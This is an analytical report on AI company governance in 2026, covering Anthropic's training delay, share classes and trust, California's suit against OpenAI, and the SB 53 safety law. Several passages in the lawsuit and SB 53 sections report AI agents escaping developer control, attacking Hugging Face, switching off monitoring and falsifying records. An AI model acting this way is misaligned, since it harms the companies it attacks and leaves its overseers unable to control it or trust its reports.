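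The charge of self-interest is harder to settle, because a rule can benefit Anthropic and still be a good rule. If every developer loses three months, the leader keeps its lead, and a rich company can accommodate evaluators more easily than a small one. But a ban on using new models for research would most hurt companies that already rely on AI to do research, including Anthropic.

In his second essay, Amodei answered part of the criticism that he wanted the industry to regulate itself. He asked for mandatory testing and for government agencies with the power to block training. He wrote that federal law should mostly be a minimum that states can exceed, and that obeying it should not protect companies from lawsuits. Mowshowitz, who is often critical of Anthropic, strongly agreed with him on both points. The power to block a model whose safety has not kept up resembles the promise that Anthropic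 gave up in February, but is better because it would also bind competitors and someone other than Anthropic would decide when it applied. Anthropic is under no such rule until Congress acts.

Some readers doubted that the delay was real. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished a round of pretraining and was moving to later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a public deception. Dearnaley pointed to the transfer of researchers, which would be a lot to give up for a pretence. METR's staff could help settle this, because they work inside the company and can ask people what they are doing.

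The timing can be read in more than one way. The dates in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) suggest that by waiting until after the share sale, Amodei avoided telling potential buyers during it that the next model would be late. But the company now has public shareholders who can sell when they dislike a decision, so further delays may be harder for it than this one.

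### California sues OpenAI

On 16 November, without waiting for Congress, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. He alleges that the company knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards or monitoring and misled the public about its safety. Smalley (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* that OpenAI officials had told Bonta's office the company lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta blames a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety.

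Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. According to the complaint, the company answered subpoenas with little more than public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. The claims rest on California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, which apply to companies in general, so he did not have to rely on the special oversight terms in his 2025 memorandum with OpenAI.

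Bonta wants penalties of $2,500 per violation. If each of the 80 incidents counted as one violation, the total would be $200,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. A court might count violations differently, for example by the number of people misled. The other demands could matter far more. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta wants a judge to order changes in how OpenAI operates and to make it give up profits from the risky practices.

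OpenAI replied that it had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand and correct the behaviour. It had published technical and independent reports, notified the organizations affected and strengthened its safeguards. It also objected that the suit singled it out over a problem "identified by every major AI lab".

METR's 44 incidents support OpenAI's point that other developers have the problem too. Amodei used the same fact in September to argue that each company should act as though the attack had been its own. It is a weaker defence in court, because Bonta alleges that OpenAI in particular ignored warnings in the weeks before the attack, though a judge has yet to decide whether it did.

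The suit may also affect what developers disclose. Bonta's complaint draws on OpenAI's own disclosures, including a report in October that agents inside the company had been able to switch off monitoring. Other companies' lawyers may conclude that publishing less is safer. Bonta would answer that he had to sue because OpenAI published too little. Independent investigators with a legal right of access would reduce the problem, because the public would depend less on what a company chose to admit.

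## Which governance arrangements have limited drift

California sued OpenAI only after OpenAI's agents had attacked another company. Founders who want to hold a company to its purpose before anything goes wrong usually use its charter and shares. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales explained why an ordinary company tends to lose its social aims over time, which they call amoral drift. OpenAI and Anthropic have both tried versions of the remedies Hart and Zingales discussed.

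### Why decent shareholders sell

Hart and Zingales assume that many shareholders care about more than money. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, which applies their theory to AI companies, explains what happens when someone bids for a company that has been avoiding a profitable but harmful practice. The bidder plans to adopt the practice, so he can pay more than the current share price. Each shareholder weighs the extra money against the harm, but she feels responsible for the harm only as far as her own decision might settle the outcome. In simplified form, she sells if

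*n* × *p* > *q* × *h*

where *n* is the number of shares she owns, *p* is the extra money per share, *q* is the chance that her decision settles the outcome, and *h* is what she would pay to prevent the harm.

Suppose a shareholder owns 100 shares and the bidder offers an extra $10 for each, a gain of $1,000. She would pay $50,000 to prevent the harm if the outcome were up to her alone. But if her chance of deciding it is 1 in 10,000, refusing to sell is worth only $5 to her, so she sells. If the other shareholders reason the same way, the bidder wins even if most of them wanted him to lose.

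Directors who expect this can keep control by adopting the harmful practice first. Many also believe that the law obliges them to maximize share value, so a company can drift even without a bidder. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave the Associated Press the example of Twitter, which Elon Musk bought in 2022 (Ortutay 2026, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*). He said Twitter's directors might have thought Musk the wrong person to police a public forum, but Musk's offer was so high that refusing it would have breached their duties. Directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) have more freedom to refuse such an offer, as a Delaware court confirmed in July 2026.

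### Three remedies

Hart and Zingales considered several ways for a founder to protect her company. She can write the social aim into its charter, issue shares with unequal votes so she can outvote everyone else, or give control to an entrenched board like that of a charitable foundation. All of these take power from ordinary shareholders and give it to the board or a controlling owner.

A charter provision does little by itself. Courts rarely second-guess directors who decide carefully and without conflicts of interest, so even an ordinary company's directors can usually consider the interests of people other than shareholders. The same deference protects directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) who neglect those interests. For this reason, some scholars cited in the Harvard chapter regard the PBC form as nearly redundant.

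Foundation-style boards have a better record, mostly in Europe, where they are more common. Foundation-owned companies have been fairly profitable, and some scholars think they better resist short-term pressure. They seem to do best when the foundation's directors keep some distance from the company's managers and think of themselves as the company's owners. OpenAI's charity shares most of its directors with the company. In *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, says of such directors that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

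The failed attempt by OpenAI's nonprofit board to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023 is the best-known test of such a board. An independent review later found that a breakdown in trust, not concerns about safety, had prompted the dismissal. The episode is therefore better evidence of how hard it was for the board to remove a chief executive than of whether it could have stopped a dangerous product.

It also exposed a gap in all three remedies. Hart and Zingales expected shareholders to apply the pressure, but OpenAI's board lost to superstakeholders, the essential staff and supplier who also had a claim on future profits. The Harvard chapter predicted in 2025 that Anthropic would face the same pressure, and concluded that AI companies must restrain everyone they pay in equity. Anthropic's 2026 share offering shows how far it has restrained them.

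### Suppliers with shares but no votes

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The company raised about $81 billion from the public and $26 billion in a private sale, mostly to companies that sell it chips or computing. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company expected to keep about $117 billion after costs, including proceeds from the extra shares its banks could buy.

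Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus as first filed, describes five classes of shares. Class A shares, which the public bought, each carry one vote and a claim on profits. Class N shares, held mainly by business partners, carry the same claim but almost no votes. Classes T, F and E carry special votes and no claim on profits. The trust holds Class T, the seven co-founders hold Class F through a company they own, and other employees receive Class E.

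After the offering, Amazon owned 14.6 per cent of Anthropic's stock and Google owned 13.4 per cent. All of these shares are Class N, so Anthropic's two largest suppliers cannot vote on ordinary matters even though they own 28 per cent of the company between them. Hart and Zingales would recommend this arrangement.

Suppliers can influence Anthropic without having votes. Anthropic has promised to spend roughly $900 billion over many years, nearly all of it on computing, and $70.7 billion of this is due within twelve months. Its contracts determine when suppliers must lend it money and what happens if it misses a payment. Broadcom supplies equipment, offers to finance some of the payments for it, and has bought about $1 billion of stock. Zinner points out that none of this proves a supplier has used its position to press Anthropic. But a supplier could threaten to enforce a contract, and no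 share structure can prevent that.

### Who chooses the seven directors

The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) gained its power over Anthropic's board gradually. Under the early terms, it would elect three of five directors by May 2027 or eight months after Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees, and by early 2025 two had left and had not been replaced. Since February 2026 the trust has elected four of seven directors.

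The trustees now choose their own successors by majority vote, after notifying a committee of Anthropic's board. They serve one-year terms and can stay indefinitely. Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve, joined in July 2026, and the Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs joined in October (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). The chair, Neil Shah, has a background in global health.

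News reports disagreed about the trust's share of the board after the offering. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) gives it four of the seven directors. Ortutay gives it three, plus a seventh director whom it nominates but can't appoint or remove without the consent of the board's nominating committee. The prospectus gives the trust a majority of the seats, but says it "generally" has the authority to fill and empty them. Zinner, who used the final version of the prospectus, counts four seats for the trust, one of which requires extra approval. NPR's number is right, but its report leaves out the condition Ortutay describes.

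| Seats | Who elects the director | Who can remove the director | In the seat in early October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | The trust | The trust | Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell, Vas Narasimhan |
| One | The trust, with the nominating committee's consent | The trust, with the committee's consent | Nobody |
| Three | Voting shareholders, with 50.1 per cent of the vote held by the founders | The same shareholders | Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Yasmin Razavi |

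The names come from *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), which describes the board before the offering. At that time, two older classes of shareholders elected the last three people named. The post mentions no condition on the trust's fourth seat.

Founders are expected to control the nominating committee, according to Ortutay, and Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, sits on it. Nasdaq normally requires such a committee to be independent, but Anthropic is exempt because the trust's majority makes it a "controlled company", as KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains. So the trust's power over the board lets a founder join the committee that can veto the trust's fourth choice.

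The founders keep 50.1 per cent of the vote even when Anthropic sells more shares to the public. If most of them cannot agree on how to vote, their votes generally follow those of the Class A shareholders (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). Their control ends after 90 days with fewer than three of them in their holding company (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported in August that Anthropic's leaders had never had extra votes before.

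### If the trustees wanted a delay

Suppose Anthropic has finished a model that would earn a lot of money. The trustees think it needs three more months of testing, but the founders want to release it now.

The trustees cannot order the delay. Popular AI notes that, according to the prospectus, they have no authority over daily management or strategy. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires their approval for some risk reports, but Anthropic adopted that policy voluntarily and issued five versions of it between February and July 2026.

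Otherwise the trustees have to work through the directors, who may not get to decide either. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas told Stokel-Walker he had seen no explicit rule requiring management to defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model. A majority of directors could presumably insist on deciding, since the board oversees management.

If the board votes, the trust's three unconditional directors might support the delay and the other three oppose it, leaving the seventh director to decide. If the seventh seat is empty, the vote is tied. Before the offering, the chief executive could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest, so an empty seat would have favoured the founders. The trustees could fill the seat only with someone the nominating committee accepts.

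A sitting seventh director is in a stronger position, because the trustees need the committee's consent to remove her and the founders cannot remove her without the trust. If she sides with the founders, the board votes four to three to release the model, and the trustees can do little about it. As Gadinis says, they "may not be able to remove a majority". If she sides with the trustees, the board approves the delay and the founders cannot punish her for it.

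The trustees can be sure of replacing only the three directors they control completely. If Liddell opposed the delay, they could replace him with someone who supported it, but they would still need a fourth vote, and the release might happen before they found a successor.

After losing a vote, the founders could try to dissolve the trust. NPR reports that this takes the approval of all seven co-founders and a majority vote of shareholders with voting rights. It does not report whether the founders' own 50.1 per cent counts towards that majority. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that founders and employees could "basically ally against the trustee". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, also concludes from the prospectus that the founders can overrule the trust with the employees' help. The employees' Class E shares, which carry votes only on certain limited matters,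 would be relevant to such an alliance.

Any one founder can prevent this by refusing, so one loyal founder is enough to protect the trust from it. AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* quotes an earlier version of Anthropic's charter, in which one route required 85 per cent of the shareholders' general voting power, excluding the trust's. That would have needed much wider agreement among investors, though not the consent of every founder.

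The founders could also threaten to leave with the staff, as Altman's supporters did in 2023. So in practice the trustees would need the support of much of the company, whatever the charter allows.

This example assumes that the trustees are more cautious than the founders, but the opposite may be true. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance, not AI safety. The only long delay on record at Anthropic, the six weeks or more announced in November 2026, came from Dario Amodei. His and his co-founders' votes protect that delay if shareholders dislike it, but they would also protect a decision by the founders to hurry.

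### Staff, founders and $232 billion

NPR puts the combined holdings of Anthropic's 5,300 employees at an estimated $232 billion, and each co-founder's stake at more than $20 billion. The other employees own an average of about $44 million each if the total excludes the founders, or at most about $17 million if it includes them. They could sell up to a tenth of their holdings on the first day of trading, but most of their wealth still depends on the share price.

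A delay that took 10 per cent off the price would cost these employees about $23 billion on paper. The trustees would lose nothing, since they hold no equity. Tallarita expects private investors to press the company when it makes safety decisions that hurt profits. Many employees joined Anthropic because they worry about AI and may accept a loss for that reason. But OpenAI also had employees who cared about its mission, and a pending share sale gave them a reason to support Altman, even though it was worth far less than Anthropic employees' shares.

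The founders have each pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, which reduces what they personally stand to gain. If the price fell by a tenth, a founder with $20 billion would lose $2 billion, but only $400 million of that would come from the part he planned to keep. The other $1.6 billion would come from his donations, and a founder who believes those donations will do great good may mind that loss just as much. The pledge also doesn't reduce the founders' votes, because their control rests on the single Class F share and not on how much stock they own.

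Anthropic has also promised at least 5 per cent of its stock to a public benefit fund. Neither gift gives an employee a financial reason to object to a release. Altman's 2015 plan to pay OpenAI's researchers in shares of other startups would have come closer to what the Harvard chapter recommends. But a company that competes for the same few researchers could hardly return to that plan now.

Anthropic defends its governance by saying that people with no financial interest sit above the board and people who understand the mission control the remaining votes. It describes its trustees as independent of management and investors (Anthropic (2026)). In its prospectus, it calls the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". On the first day of trading, Amodei said that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident its systems were safe, and that the offering left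 it financially stronger and more determined.

His point about money has some merit. Even with no revenue, the $117 billion would cover more than one and a half times the payments due in the next year, so Anthropic can afford to release a model three months late, unlike a company about to run out of cash. But the payments grow after that, on the assumption that Anthropic's sales will keep growing.

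His promise went further than the prospectus. Mowshowitz read the prospectus in October and concluded that Anthropic would bring in embedded evaluators on its own but would slow down only if the whole industry did. A month later, Anthropic postponed its next model without an industry-wide agreement to slow down, so its leaders were willing to do more than they had told investors to expect.

### What the stock market adds

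Selling shares forced Anthropic to disclose more. On 22 October 2026, *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article in Bilanz, still described the trust as opaque and its terms as undisclosed. Four days later, anyone could read in the prospectus how the trust and the founders divided their votes. Gadinis thinks the pressure to be open with investors could be as powerful as the formal structure.

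But securities law protects people who buy shares, and a company can satisfy it by describing a danger accurately. Anthropic warned investors that its safeguards might prove inadequate and that people might circumvent its restrictions. That warning makes it harder for a buyer to complain of being misled, but the danger to everyone else stays the same. Vague promises also carry less legal risk than precise ones. Google put its motto "Don't be evil" in its 2004 prospectus, but the motto had no legal force.

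The listing also makes it much easier to sue Anthropic for neglecting its public benefit. Delaware requires shareholders who bring such a suit against a private PBC to own at least 2 per cent of it, which would have cost $30 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation that Reuters expected. Now that Anthropic is listed, they need only $2 million in shares. That is about 24,000 shares at the offering price of $83, which a small foundation or a group of worried investors could buy.

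Such a plaintiff would still have to overcome the courts' deference to directors. Shareholder lawsuits against the trustees are an even less likely safeguard. According to the Harvard chapter, shareholders might sue a trustee who harmed the company, but would have little reason to sue one who allowed an unsafe and profitable strategy. OpenAI has not yet faced the disclosure requirements of a public offering. It filed preliminary papers in June 2026, but Altman said in September that it had delayed its plans.

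### California's safety law

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026 and made part of the voluntary system compulsory. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, publish information about the risks of each new frontier model, and regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

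Under SB 53, each developer still writes its own framework. If it makes a major change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. A company breaks the law if it ignores a promise in its framework, but not if it withdraws the promise first and explains why. The law can therefore be enforced against a company that quietly departs from its policy, but it permits open changes such as Anthropic's decision, in the law's second month, to drop its general duty to pause.

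Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. A loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone, whereas the attack on Hugging Face damaged computer systems. A model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring also counts, if this happens outside a test meant to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. It is debatable whether the agents' work on falsifying records qualifies.

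SB 53 also protects whistleblowers among the employees responsible for managing the most serious risks. A developer may not punish them for reporting a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or a breach of the law, to the attorney general, federal authorities or a manager. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe the report is true but does not have to prove it. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and tell anyone who uses it what they are doing about the report.

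This could matter a great deal, because Jan Leike at OpenAI and Jacob Coxon at Anthropic went public as they were leaving, when they could no longer change much from the inside. But the special protection leaves out engineers whose jobs do not include those risks, and they may be the first to notice a problem. It also does not cover losses on an employee's own shares. If her report lowers the share price, she may lose more than her annual salary even if no one retaliates.

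Under SB 53, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, by Mowshowitz's account, or $1 million about every eight minutes. The small size of these fines may be why Rob Bonta relied on older laws when he sued OpenAI, since the court orders he wants could cost the company much more.

### The arrangements compared

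| Arrangement | Who holds the power | Whose money the holder depends on | What it can stop | Tests so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charity board | Directors of OpenAI's charity and their safety committee | OpenAI's, since its shares supply most of the charity's wealth | A release, or a director's tenure | Could not make Altman's dismissal last in 2023; the committee later delayed two models |
| Trust | Up to five LTBT trustees | They hold no Anthropic shares | No release directly; it can replace three directors alone | No public conflict with the founders |
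| Voluntary policy | The company's leaders | Customers and investors | Whatever the leaders will still enforce | Led to stronger safeguards in 2025; Anthropic dropped its general duty to pause in 2026 |
| Attorneys general | Elected officials in California and Delaware | State taxpayers | Misuse of a charity's assets, or breaches of state law | Kept OpenAI's charity in control in 2025; California's new suit is pending |
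| Private lawsuits | A judge, once someone with the right to sue does so | The plaintiff's own | Unlawful conduct, usually afterwards | Musk lost because he sued too late |
| Securities disclosure | Regulators and investors | Federal taxpayers; investors' own returns | Misleading investors | Brought Anthropic's voting structure into the open |
| Embedded evaluators | Outside experts whom a developer admits | Donors, for METR; Accenture expects joint investment with Anthropic | Nothing, but they can publish findings | METR began at Anthropic in October 2026 |
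| Statute (SB 53) | California's attorney general | State taxpayers | Breaking a published framework, hiding incidents or punishing whistleblowers | Bonta's suit against OpenAI relies on older laws |

The attorneys general have the clearest success, partly because OpenAI had published its plan before they intervened, so comparing the plan with the settlement shows what they changed. By contrast, nobody knows what Anthropic would have done without its trust. The attorneys general also did not need the support of OpenAI's staff, unlike the charity's board in 2023.

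This success would be hard to repeat elsewhere. The attorneys general got their strongest powers from OpenAI's history as a charity, and they used those powers when the company wanted to close a deal. Anthropic has been a for-profit company from the start, so no attorney general had the same power over its share offering. Their offices also can't easily judge whether a particular model is safe, which is why the settlement left that to the charity's committee.

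The two delays by OpenAI's committee are the best evidence that an arrangement inside a company can restrain it. However, that evidence comes from the committee's own chair, and outsiders can't tell whether the delays hurt OpenAI much.

Anthropic's voluntary policy also worked for a time, when it led to better filters against misuse. But those filters allowed a release to go ahead, while a pause would have stopped the company's main work. Its leaders withdrew the promise to pause before they had to keep it.

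METR's embedded evaluators can see what happens inside Anthropic but cannot stop it. Anthropic's trustees can replace directors, but they need someone to tell them when they should. Since April 2026, Anthropic's policy has let the trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers, so a worrying finding could reach people with votes on the board. Anthropic can still withdraw that right by rewriting the policy, and it can end METR's access. Amodei has asked Congress to pass a law that would put both the evaluators' access and the power to block a model beyond the company's control.
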